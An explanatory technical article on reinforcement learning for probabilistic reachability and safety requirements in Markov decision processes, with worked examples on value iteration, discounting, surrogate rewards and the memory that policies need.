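# Using reinforcement learning to find policies that meet probabilistic reachability and safety requirements

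## The problem: reaching a goal or staying safe with a required probability

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act through trial and error, usually to obtain a large total reward. In many applications, though, the program must meet a requirement with a given probability. A robot may have to reach its charging dock with probability above 0.95, or a controller may have to ensure, with probability above 0.999, that a tank never overflows. The system responds to actions at random, and the program doesn't know the probabilities of those responses. It has to find a rule for choosing actions that meets the requirement with probability above the stated threshold, or establish that no such rule exists. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case, in which a robot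 moves on a grid under random disturbances and the question is whether any way of steering it reaches certain cells with more than the required probability.

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, has exact methods for computing the probability of reaching a goal or staying safe, but they need the probabilities of each action's outcomes as input. Reinforcement learning does not need these, but it maximises sums of rewards, and a probability of success is not obviously such a sum.

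### States, actions and policies

The common model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, including a start state; a finite set of actions; and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s, a, s′) of moving to each next state s′. For a fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot on a grid whose "move east" action normally takes it one cell east, but takes it one cell north when a navigation component fails.

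From here on, the example is a much smaller MDP with three states: start, goal and trap. Two actions are available in the start state.

| Action | moves to goal | moves to trap | stays at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| LONG | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

SHORT can reach the goal but risks ending in the trap. LONG reaches the goal one time in ten, and a failed attempt only loses time. The goal and the trap are absorbing, meaning that every action taken there leads back to the same state.

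A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions, such as start, LONG, start, LONG, goal and then goal forever. A policy is a rule that chooses each action based on the states seen so far, possibly with some randomness. A memoryless policy, such as "always LONG", depends only on the current state. The policy "LONG seven times, then SHORT" is not memoryless because it requires counting the actions taken so far.

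Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how a run unfolds, so every finite beginning of a run has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Under "always LONG", the probability of finding the gate shut twice and then open on the third try is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

### What the learner has to work with

In the learning version of the problem, the learner knows the states, the actions and the start state, but not the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) lets the learner interact with the process only through two operations. Calling reset() puts the process back in its start state, and calling step(a) performs action a, draws the next state from the hidden probabilities and returns it. The process may be a software simulation or a physical robot.

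This is sampling access. A learner that calls reset() and step(SHORT) a hundred times will reach the goal about ninety times, perhaps 87 or 94, but it never observes the probability 0.9 directly. Some work also removes reset(). In the example, the first fall into the trap would then end all learning.

### Three probabilities, with and without a time limit

The reachability probability of a fixed policy is the probability that a run ever enters a goal state. The time-limited reachability probability is the probability that a run does so within k steps. Raising k can only add runs that reach the goal in time, so the time-limited probability never decreases as k grows, and it converges to the unlimited one.

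"Always SHORT" reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and it does so on the first step or never. "Always LONG" fails to reach the goal within k steps only if the gate stays shut k times in a row, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^k. That is 0.1 after one step, 0.651 after ten, 0.948 after 28 and 0.953 after 29. Over unlimited time it is exactly 1. (There is still a possible run in which the gate never opens, but its probability is 0.)

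A policy is feasible if its probability of meeting the requirement exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and unlimited time, LONG is feasible and SHORT is not. With a limit of ten steps, neither is feasible.

The safety probability of a policy is the probability that a run never enters an unsafe state, either ever or within the first k steps. Each run either enters an unsafe state or does not, and the two cases exclude each other, so

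safety probability = 1 − probability of reaching an unsafe state,

and this holds with a time limit as well as without one. The best achievable safety probability is therefore 1 minus the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the trap is the unsafe state, SHORT has safety probability 0.9 and LONG has 1.

Most practical requirements combine reaching a goal with staying safe. The reach-avoid probability is the probability of reaching a goal state before any unsafe state. In the example, it equals the reachability probability because a run that falls into the trap never reaches the goal. If the robot could climb out of the trap and walk on to the goal, SHORT would reach the goal with probability 1, but its reach-avoid probability would still be 0.9.

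Verification researchers write such requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. One pattern from it is enough here:

P^max_{>p}(a₁ U a₂).

The formula P^max_{>p}(a₁ U a₂) means "the maximal probability of a₁ until a₂ exceeds p", where a₁ and a₂ are labels on states and the maximum is over all policies. A run satisfies a₁ U a₂ if it reaches a state labeled a₂ and every state before that is labeled a₁. A subscript T on the U means the run must do this within T steps. The formula expresses the reach-avoid requirement if a₁ is "not unsafe" and a₂ is "goal", and plain reachability if a₁ is a label that holds in every state. Safety can be expressed with the same pattern, because a run stays safe exactly when it doesn't satisfy "anything until unsafe". In the example, P^max_{>0.95}(not trap U goal) is true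 at the start because the policy LONG reaches the goal while avoiding the trap with probability above 0.95.

### Computing the answer when the model is known

Write V(s) for the maximal probability of reaching the goal from state s. After one step the same problem starts again from wherever the process has landed, which gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

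For a reach-avoid requirement, V(s) is also 0 at every unsafe state. If there is a time limit, the best probability with h + 1 steps left is the best average that any action can achieve, where the average is over the possible next states and uses the best probability from each with h steps left.

In the unlimited version, the equations can have more than one solution, as the example shows. For plain reachability, the equation at the trap is V(trap) = V(trap), which every number satisfies. The true values are the smallest solution, as Brázdil and colleagues note, so V(trap) = 0. With this value, the equation at the start becomes V(start) = max{0.9, 0.1 + 0.9 · V(start)}, whose only solution is 1. If SHORT were the only action, choosing V(trap) = 1 would change V(start) from the correct 0.9 to 1.

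Value iteration solves the equation by starting with 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The k-th round gives the maximal probability of reaching the goal within k steps. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) explains that the results therefore approach the true value from below. At the start state, the value after round k is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1), which gives 0.9, 0.91, 0.919 and so on. It first exceeds 0.95 in the eighth round. The counting policy achieves this value by choosing LONG up to seven times, then SHORT if the gate is still shut.

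It is less obvious when to stop value iteration. According to Brázdil and colleagues, popular verification tools had no sound stopping rule for it until about a decade ago, and could stop far from the true result. If the gate in the example opens one time in a million instead of one in ten, LONG still reaches the goal with probability 1, but value iteration goes from 0.9 in the first round to 0.9000001 in the second. A program that stops when the numbers change by less than a millionth would report about 0.9 and wrongly call the threshold of 0.95 out of reach. Newer methods also compute an upper bound, and stop when the lower and upper bounds are close enough.

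Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, gives exact answers instead. The linear program finds the smallest non-negative numbers x(s) such that x is 1 at the goal and, for every other state and every action, x(s) is at least Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′). In the example, SHORT gives the constraint x(start) ≥ 0.9, and LONG gives x(start) ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 · x(start), which simplifies to x(start) ≥ 1, so the smallest solution has x(start) = 1. Polynomial-time algorithms for linear programs have long existed. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial one, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the length of the numbers in the problem. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts the problem it solves among the big open questions of optimisation.

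Value iteration is slower than linear programming in theory, since it can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case, but it tends to be faster in practice. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, report that it often outperforms general-purpose linear programming solvers on common verification benchmarks. Brázdil and colleagues write that linear programming often falls behind at a few thousand states, and that value iteration itself runs out of time or memory at a few million. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes value iteration as the most common choice in verification tools because it scales well and is fast. A third standard technique, policy iteration, improves a policy step by step until it is optimal.

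### End components

The trap was a trivial example of a set of states in which a policy can keep the process forever. Such sets cause trouble throughout this subject. Another example has two rooms, A and B. The only action in A leads to B with certainty. In B, one action leads back to A with certainty, and the other leaves both rooms permanently, reaching the goal with probability 0.5 and a trap otherwise. A policy can keep the process moving between the two rooms forever by always choosing to go back to A.

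The two rooms and the two actions that connect them form an end component. An end component is a set of states and actions in which none of the actions can lead out of the set, and the process can get from any state in the set to any other using only those actions. The exit action in B is available but is not part of the component.

For the rooms, the Bellman equation gives V(A) = V(B) and V(B) = max{V(A), 0.5}. Any common value from 0.5 to 1 satisfies both. The true value is 0.5, because moving back and forth between the rooms never reaches the goal. But an upper bound that starts at 1 in both rooms will never decrease, because each update copies the other room's bound of 1. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only reason upper bounds fail to converge, so their algorithms look for these components.

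Under any policy, a run will with probability 1 eventually enter an end component and stay there. In the running example, goal and trap are each a one-state end component. The start state with LONG is not an end component because every try has a chance of leaving, even though the process stays there for ten steps on average.

### Q-learning and the discount factor

A learner with only reset() and step(a) cannot do any of these computations, since they all use P. Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, does not need P. It keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When a step from s with action a brings reward r and leads to s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available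 in s′ and γ is the discount factor. With an old entry of 0.5, no reward, a best next entry of 0.8, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 0.72 and the new entry is 0.522. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps trying every action. Shao (2025) states in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that the learner must visit every pair of state and action infinitely often for the table to converge to the correct values. The fraction α must also shrink at a suitable rate. This convergence result does not give a time by which the entries will be accurate, and methods that keep confidence bounds around each entry exist partly to provide one.

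The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late is worth about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum of infinitely many rewards finite and gives the Bellman equation for rewards a single solution, whereas the reachability equation can have many. Tasks with a fixed number of steps can do without discounting because their sums are finite anyway. As Shao notes, discounting also creates a systematic bias towards rewards that come soon. In a reachability probability over unlimited time, arriving at step 200 counts exactly as much as arriving at step 1. LONG's advantage over SHORT comes entirely from late arrivals, so any surrogate reward, a reward signal that stands in for the probability, has to be designed with γ in mind.

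## What counts as success, and which policies must be searched

A request for a policy that reaches the goal with probability above p can mean three different tasks. Finding means producing any feasible policy, that is, one whose probability of reaching the goal exceeds p. Maximising means producing a policy that makes this probability as high as possible. Deciding means determining whether a feasible policy exists.

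Maximising also solves the other two tasks. If the best policy's probability V exceeds p, that policy is feasible; otherwise, no policy is. But maximising can take far more work than necessary. With a threshold of 0.85, SHORT is feasible, and a learner that has tried it often enough can stop without discovering that LONG reaches the goal with probability 1.

Searching for the best policy when any policy above the threshold would do wastes the most samples when several policies are almost equally good. Suppose one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.97 and another with 0.9701, and the threshold is 0.95. Both clear it by about 0.02, but ranking them means detecting a difference of 0.0001. The error of an estimated probability shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate 200 times more precise takes about 40,000 times as many samples. Palasamudram, Svoboda and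 colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, want an exactly optimal policy, so their error has to fall below the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal policy. The precision needed to find a policy that meets the threshold, or to decide whether one exists, depends instead on how far the probabilities lie from the threshold.

That distance can also be tiny or zero. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the maximal probability never equals p. If SHORT were the only action and the threshold were 0.9, the observed frequency of success would keep moving above and below 0.9, and no number of samples would show whether the requirement can be met.

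Showing that no policy meets the requirements usually takes more samples than showing that one does, because it needs evidence about every policy. The set of policies is huge, since a policy may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random. In practice, a learner searches a smaller class. Any feasible policy it finds there is a correct answer, but if the class is too small, the learner may report that no feasible policy exists when one does. How small the class can be without causing this error depends on the requirement.

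### One probability, unlimited time

For a single reachability probability without a deadline, it is enough to search memoryless deterministic policies, which choose the same action every time they visit a state. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) restates the classic theorem that a single such policy attains the maximal probability from every state.

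Memory doesn't help because the effects of each action depend only on the current state, so the best way to continue is the same however the process got there. Randomising doesn't help either, because a random choice succeeds with an average of the actions' success probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them.

A policy that always picks an action attaining the maximum in the Bellman equation can still fail. In the two-room example, going back to A and leaving B both have value 0.5, yet a policy that goes back every time never reaches the goal. The policy has to pick a maximizing action that also gives the process some chance of getting closer to the goal.

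A reach-avoid probability reduces to the same case, because making every unsafe state absorbing turns it into plain reachability. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* that the result also holds for a safety probability on its own.

The number of memoryless deterministic policies is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state. The running example has two such policies. Ten states with four actions each give 1,048,576, and a hundred such states give about 10^60, which is too many to try one by one. Because the class is finite, there is still a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the error is below this gap, as Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a near-optimal policy from the class must be exactly optimal. In a larger class the gap can disappear. For example, the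 policy "LONG n times, then SHORT" reaches the goal with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9^n, which approaches 1 as n grows but never equals it.

### Deadlines

The best action under a deadline can depend on the time left. With one step left, SHORT succeeds with probability 0.9 and LONG with 0.1. With two steps left, SHORT still gives 0.9, but LONG gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, because a failed attempt at LONG leaves time for SHORT. LONG is also better with more than two steps left, so the best plan for h steps is to choose LONG until the last step and then SHORT. This is the counting policy behind the results of value iteration. Its success probability, 1 − 0.1 × 0.9^(h−1), first exceeds 0.95 at h = 8, whereas LONG alone needs 29 steps.

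No memoryless policy reaches a success probability of 0.95 in eight steps. Always choosing LONG succeeds with probability 0.57, and always choosing SHORT with probability 0.9. The best memoryless policy that randomises at each visit to the start state picks SHORT a little less than half the time and succeeds with probability about 0.908. A learner that searched only memoryless policies would therefore wrongly conclude that 0.95 is unachievable.

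Wang and colleagues handle requirements with a deadline by treating the number of steps left as part of the state. They store a separate value and action choice for each combination of state and steps left. For a deadline of h steps, this makes the table h times as long, but a deterministic memoryless policy is again enough in the enlarged process.

A policy that is feasible over unlimited time is also feasible under a long enough deadline. Berthon and colleagues derive a sufficient length from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. Suppose a policy needs only finite memory and reaches the goal with probability P > p. Let E be its expected number of steps to the goal, counting runs that never arrive as zero. Then the probability of reaching the goal within any deadline longer than E/(P − p) steps is still above p. For LONG and a threshold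 of 0.95, E is 10 and P − p is 0.05, so the formula gives 200 steps. The bound is crude, since 29 steps are enough.

### Separate thresholds for reaching and for safety

A reach-avoid probability combines two wishes in one number. Often an operator wants to set them separately, for example because an idle robot is a nuisance and a crashed one is expensive. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between two actions:

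| Action | goal | unsafe | harmless dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.7 and enter the unsafe state with probability at most 0.06. Always picking A is too dangerous and always picking B reaches the goal too rarely, so no deterministic policy meets both thresholds. If the robot picks A with probability x, it reaches the goal with probability 0.5 + 0.4x and becomes unsafe with probability 0.1x. The goal threshold requires x ≥ 0.5 and the safety threshold requires x ≤ 0.6, so the policy meets both exactly when 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6.

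Such a policy keeps the risk within the limit of 0.06 only on average over the coin toss. When the coin picks A, the robot takes a risk of 0.1. Accepting this is reasonable for an operator whose fleet makes the trip a thousand times, but less so for a single trip with people on board.

Randomising between deterministic policies can achieve combinations of probabilities that no single deterministic policy achieves. Plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of meeting the two requirements. Choosing randomly between two policies at the start can give any point on the line segment between them, depending on the odds, so the achievable points form a convex set. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025), a survey of how complex policies need to be, reports a general theorem that Randour proved with James Main. It states that every achievable combination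 of expected payoffs can be obtained by mixing a bounded number of deterministic policies, as long as the expected payoffs are finite. The deterministic policies in the mixture may need memory.

The policy can still be memoryless if every requirement is a lower bound on the probability of reaching some set of absorbing states. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) proved this in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2007. Their method is a linear program with one variable for each state and action, the expected number of times that the policy takes that action there. The constraints require the process to leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry. In each state, the policy then picks each action with probability proportional to its variable. The theorem applies to the robot example because the limit of 0.06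 on the unsafe state amounts to reaching either the goal or the dead end, which are both absorbing, with probability at least 0.94.

Solving the program answers the question for one pair of thresholds in polynomial time. Computing the whole trade-off curve between two probabilities can be harder. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states, but they also show how to approximate the curve efficiently to any fixed accuracy.

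### When the policy must be able to give up for good

Omidi and colleagues consider a seemingly identical situation. They maximise the probability of reaching the goal before any unsafe state, while keeping the probability of ever becoming unsafe below 1 − δ. Goal and unsafe states are absorbing. Yet they prove that memoryless policies, which they call stationary, can have a probability of reaching the goal that is almost 1 lower than the best policy's, even with randomisation.

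Their example has a start state, a goal and an unsafe state. The start state has two actions, called TRY and WAIT here. WAIT stays at the start. TRY also stays there with probability 0.9. When it leaves, it goes to the unsafe state with probability β and to the goal with probability 1 − β. A memoryless policy that picks TRY with any positive probability will keep picking it until the process leaves, so it ends up unsafe with probability β. The only other memoryless policy always waits. If the limit on the probability of becoming unsafe is β(1 − β), just below β, always waiting is the only memoryless policy allowed, and it never reaches the goal.

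Now suppose the policy chooses at random once, at the start. With probability 1 − β it always tries, and otherwise it always waits. The probability of becoming unsafe is then (1 − β)β, exactly the limit, and the probability of reaching the goal is (1 − β)², which is 0.81 for β = 0.1 and 0.98 for β = 0.01. The best allowed memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability 0 in both cases.

The authors compute such policies with a linear program whose main variables z(s, a) are long-run frequencies: the fraction of all time steps, in the long run, that the process spends in state s taking action a. A process that enters the goal stays there, so its long-run share of time in the goal equals the probability of reaching it. A second set of variables y(s, a) describes how the process gets from the start to its long-run behaviour. With all variables non-negative, the program is:

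- maximise the sum of z(s, a) over the goal states;
- for every state j, Σ z(j, a) = Σ P(s, a, j) · z(s, a), so that the frequencies are in balance;
- for every state j, Σ z(j, a) + Σ y(j, a) − Σ P(s, a, j) · y(s, a) equals 1 if j is the start and 0 otherwise;
- the sum of z(s, a) over all states that are not unsafe is at least δ.

For β = 0.1, the solution has a frequency of 0.81 for the goal, 0.09 for the unsafe state and 0.1 for waiting at the start, and y for TRY is 9. Omidi and colleagues turn this solution into a policy using a single bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the policy chooses actions in proportion to y, which here means TRY. At each visit to a state, the bit flips to 1 with probability z/(z + y), where z and y are that state's totals over all actions. At the start state this is 0.1/9.1, or 1 in 91. Once the bit is 1, it stays 1 and the policy follows z, which here means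 WAIT. Over a whole run, the policy switches to WAIT with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps choosing TRY until the process leaves the start state, so the probabilities are the same as with the coin toss.

A clock can replace the bit. A policy that depends only on the state and the time can choose TRY with probability 0.9 at first, then lower that probability gradually but fast enough that a tenth of the runs never leave the start. A memoryless policy cannot permanently stop trying after it has begun.

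This does not contradict the 2007 theorem, which applies only when every requirement is a lower bound on the probability of reaching absorbing states. An upper limit on the probability of becoming unsafe is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. Here a run can stay safe forever by waiting at the start, which is not an absorbing state. In the robot example, by contrast, every run that stayed safe ended in an absorbing state. Etessami and colleagues note that more general combinations of requirements can require policies that use both randomness and memory.

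They also give a construction that makes the theorem apply to such cases. Here it adds an absorbing state, "parked", and an action at the start state that leads to it and means "wait from now on". The requirements become reaching the goal with probability at least 0.81 and reaching either the goal or "parked" with probability at least 0.91. In this enlarged model, a memoryless policy can meet both requirements by parking with probability 1/91 at each visit to the start state and trying otherwise. In the original model, parking corresponds to a permanent switch of policy, and remembering the switch takes one bit, the same bit that the 2026 method uses.

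How much this matters in practice depends on whether the safety limit binds and whether there is somewhere safe to wait. Omidi and colleagues tested a ship that steers towards a port in random wind, between river banks and around an island. It may anchor forever in a patch of shallow water. Their switching policy had these outcomes:

| Required safety probability | reaches port | anchors forever | hits bank or island |
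|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |

At 0.65 the limit does not bind, so only one probability is left to maximise and a memoryless policy does equally well. Over twelve safety levels, the switching policy's advantage ranged from zero to 16%. The advantage was largest at a level of 0.9322, where the switching policy reached the port with probability 0.160 and the memoryless policy with probability 0.138. That memoryless policy was a particular one built from the same solution of the linear program, so the advantage over the best memoryless policy may be smaller.

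A policy also needs memory when it must visit several targets that are not absorbing, because it has to track which ones it has visited. Berthon and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a policy can visit all of n such targets with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Randomness can sometimes replace memory. Randour gives the example of a junction with two branches, both of which the process must visit infinitely often. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same branch every time. A policy with one bit of memory can alternate between them, but a memoryless policy that tosses a coin at each visit also succeeds with probability 1.

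## Rewards that stand in for the probability of reaching a goal

When there is one goal and no time limit, a memoryless deterministic policy is enough to maximise the probability of reaching the goal, and Q-learning outputs such policies. But Q-learning maximises expected reward, so it helps only if the reward ranks policies in the same order as their probabilities of reaching the goal. If the question is whether that probability meets a threshold p, the correct ranking is not enough, because the learner also has to compare a probability with p.

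### Reward 1 on first arrival

The obvious reward is 1 when a run first enters the goal and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, a run's total reward is 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected return equals its reachability probability. This is 0.9 for SHORT and 1 for LONG.

These values are difficult to learn. Q-learning updates each entry from other entries, so at best it finds a solution of the Bellman equation, and without discounting there can be many. In the two-room example, the agent can loop between A and B or try an exit from B that succeeds half the time. Suppose every entry starts at 1, a common way to make the learner try every action. The entry for the exit falls to 0.5 because half the exits fail. The other two entries stay at 1, because the target for "A to B" is the larger of B's two entries and the target for "back to A" is A's entry.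 The learned policy therefore chooses "back to A" over the exit and never reaches the goal.

Starting the entries at 0 is safer, but it doesn't rule out the error. A lucky series of exits can temporarily push the exit's entry up to 0.6. If the learner goes round the loop often enough during that time, both loop entries rise above 0.5 and stay there after the exit's entry has come back down. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) gives a smaller example with a single state and an action that stays in it, where any value of at least 0.5 for staying solves the equation.

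Setting the value of hopeless states to 0 removes the extra solutions. For a fixed policy, *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) proves that the equation has a single solution once every state that reaches the goal with probability 0 has the value 0. When the policy is still open, one can change the process instead. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a reduction that shrinks each end component with a way out to a single state and merges the ones without a way out into a sink. Both repairs require knowing which transitions are possible, and a learner with sampling access doesn't know that at the start. (Rewards for repeated visits have the same defect when one of their two discount factors is 1, as Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*.)

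### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

With a discount factor γ below 1, a run that reaches the goal at step T earns γ^T instead of 1. A policy's value is then the expected value of γ^T, where runs that never reach the goal count as 0. Some papers give the reward one step earlier, which divides every value by γ but doesn't change how the policies rank.

The discounted value is also the probability of reaching the goal before being stopped, if at every step some outside event ends the run with probability 1 − γ, whatever the learner does. This is because a run survives T steps with probability γ^T. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) models this event as a move to an extra absorbing state with zero reward, and warns that the model is inaccurate if the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action.

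For a machine with a limited life, reading γ as the probability of surviving each step also suggests what its value should be. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates a γ of about 0.999998 for a plant with one decision an hour and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. With γ = 0.9, a run would end after ten steps on average, and with γ = 0.99, after a hundred.

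Discounting prevents the loop. It acts like a chance of being stopped at every step, so no policy can keep the process in the two rooms forever, and the Bellman equation has only one solution. At γ = 0.9, room A is worth 0.405. In room B, taking the exit is worth 0.45 and going back to A is worth about 0.36, so the learner takes the exit.

But discounting also changes the comparison between SHORT and LONG. SHORT reaches the goal at step 1 or never, so its value is 0.9γ. The value V of LONG satisfies V = γ(0.1 + 0.9V), which gives V = 0.1γ/(1 − 0.9γ).

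| γ | SHORT | LONG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.655 |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.990 |

At γ = 0.9, a learner that solves its problem perfectly returns SHORT, which is infeasible for the threshold of 0.95, instead of LONG, which is feasible. In each step of LONG, the run is stopped with probability 0.1, and it continues with the gate open with probability 0.09, so LONG reaches the goal in slightly less than half of all runs. The two policies have equal values at γ = 80/81, about 0.988. At γ = 0.99, LONG has the higher value, but that value is 0.908, and it reaches 0.95 only when γ is about 0.995.

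### Comparing a discounted value with a threshold

Since γ^T is never above 1, a policy's discounted value is never above its reachability probability. A policy is therefore feasible if its exact discounted value, or a reliable lower bound on that value, exceeds p. An entry in a Q-table is neither, because it may still be too high when learning stops. A discounted value of p or less doesn't rule out feasibility. At γ = 0.99, even the best memoryless policy has a value below 0.95, although a feasible policy exists.

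The discounted value is lower than the probability by an amount that depends on how long the policy takes. For every T, γ^T is at least 1 − (1 − γ)T. Averaging over runs shows that the gap is at most (1 − γ)E, where E is again the expected number of steps to the goal, with runs that never arrive counted as zero. LONG has E = 10 and clears the threshold by 0.05, so any γ above 0.995 is guaranteed to be high enough. This bound is very close to the true crossing point. If the gate opens one time in a million, E is a million, and the same margin requires a γ of about 0.99999995. The learner can't tell whether its γ is high enough, because E depends on transition probabilities it doesn't know.

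Xuan and Wang use discounting only to find out which states cannot reach the goal at all under the current policy. A discounted value is 0 exactly when the reachability probability is 0, however small γ is. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the discounted value of each state under the current policy, and treat states with an estimate of at most ε as hopeless.
2. Fix those states at 0 and the goal at 1, and estimate the values of the rest without discounting. The equation now has only one solution.
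3. For every state and action, sample next states and average their values.
4. Switch to another action only where it beats the current one by more than a margin δ.

In the running example, if the algorithm starts from SHORT, its second step gives the start state the value 0.9. Using LONG once and then SHORT has value 0.91, so the algorithm switches to LONG if δ is below 0.01. It then computes a value of 1 for LONG and stops. In the two-room example, if the algorithm starts from the loop, it gives both rooms the value 0 and switches to the exit.

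Xuan and Wang prove that the evaluation converges to the true probabilities and that the algorithm stops at an optimal policy, but the proof has conditions that a learner cannot check. The cut-off ε must be below the smallest positive discounted value. With γ = 0.9 and a gate that opens one time in a million, LONG has a discounted value of about 0.000009, so a cut-off of 0.001 would wrongly classify the start state as unable to reach the goal. The algorithm also samples next states from arbitrary states, which reset() and step(a) do not allow.

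### Why no discounted reward works for every process

Alur and colleagues prove that no general translation can turn a reachability goal into a discounted reward without using the transition probabilities. Such a translation would take the states, actions and goal, and return a reward and a discount factor. For all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the discounted reward would also have to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The result covers not only a reward of 1 on arrival but also rewards for progress and rewards that depend on the whole history.

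Their proof uses a process much like the running example. A quick action leads to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. A slow action leads to a waiting state, where the process stays with probability p₃ at each step and otherwise moves to the goal. Suppose the reward and γ are already fixed.

When p₁ = p₃ = 1, the quick action always reaches the goal and the slow one waits forever, so a correct reward must give immediate arrival a higher value than endless waiting, by some margin m. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t total less than half of m. If p₃ is instead very slightly below 1, the process almost certainly waits for at least t steps after the slow action. During those steps the run is identical to endless waiting, and later rewards are too heavily discounted to make up the difference. The slow action therefore still has a lower value than the quick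 one, even if p₁ also drops slightly below 1. But the slow action now reaches the goal with probability 1 and the quick one only with probability p₁, so maximizing the reward selects the wrong action.

For any given probabilities, there is a high enough γ, but no single γ is high enough for all probabilities. With γ = 0.999, which looks safe in the table, SHORT overtakes LONG again if the gate opens less often than about once in 112 tries. Alur and colleagues note that the same argument applies to safety requirements.

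A reduction may also change the process along with the reward, as long as the learner can simulate the new process with the old one's step function. Such a reduction is robust if near-optimal policies for the reward are also near-optimal for the probability of reaching the goal. No reduction of this kind from reachability to discounted rewards is robust. Discounted rewards have learning algorithms with bounded sample counts, so a robust reduction would yield such an algorithm for reachability, and none can exist.

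### Average reward, and a series of discounted problems

The impossibility result applies only to discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues also give a reward that works with the long-run average per step instead. The reward is 0 until the run visits the goal, then 1 at every step forever. The average tends to 1 for a run that reaches the goal and stays at 0 for one that doesn't, so a policy's expected long-run average equals its reachability probability. Swapping the two reward values handles safety.

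The effect of a delay on the average shrinks slowly as the number of steps grows. Over the first ten steps, LONG averages 0.35 and SHORT averages 0.81. Over the first hundred, LONG is just ahead, with 0.900 against 0.891, and over the first thousand it averages 0.990 against 0.899.

Earlier convergence proofs for algorithms that learn from average rewards assumed, for example, that the process can always get from any state to any other, or that its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on what happens early on. A process that ends in either a goal or a trap violates both assumptions. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, gave the first convergence proof without such assumptions. Their algorithm solves an endless series of discounted problems. In stage k, it sets the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/k and calls a standard algorithm for discounted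 rewards. With probability at least 1 − 1/k², this returns a policy whose expected discounted sum is within 1/k of the best possible.

This works partly because the failure probabilities 1/k² add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In addition, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal for every γ above a certain level, a property known as Blackwell optimality, which also makes it optimal for the long-run average. Once γ has passed that level, a slightly worse policy can still fall within the tolerance of 1/k at first. With a reward of 1 per step, however, discounted sums grow in proportion to k, so a fixed difference in probability produces a growing difference in reward while the tolerance shrinks. As there are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, only the optimal ones eventually remain within the tolerance.

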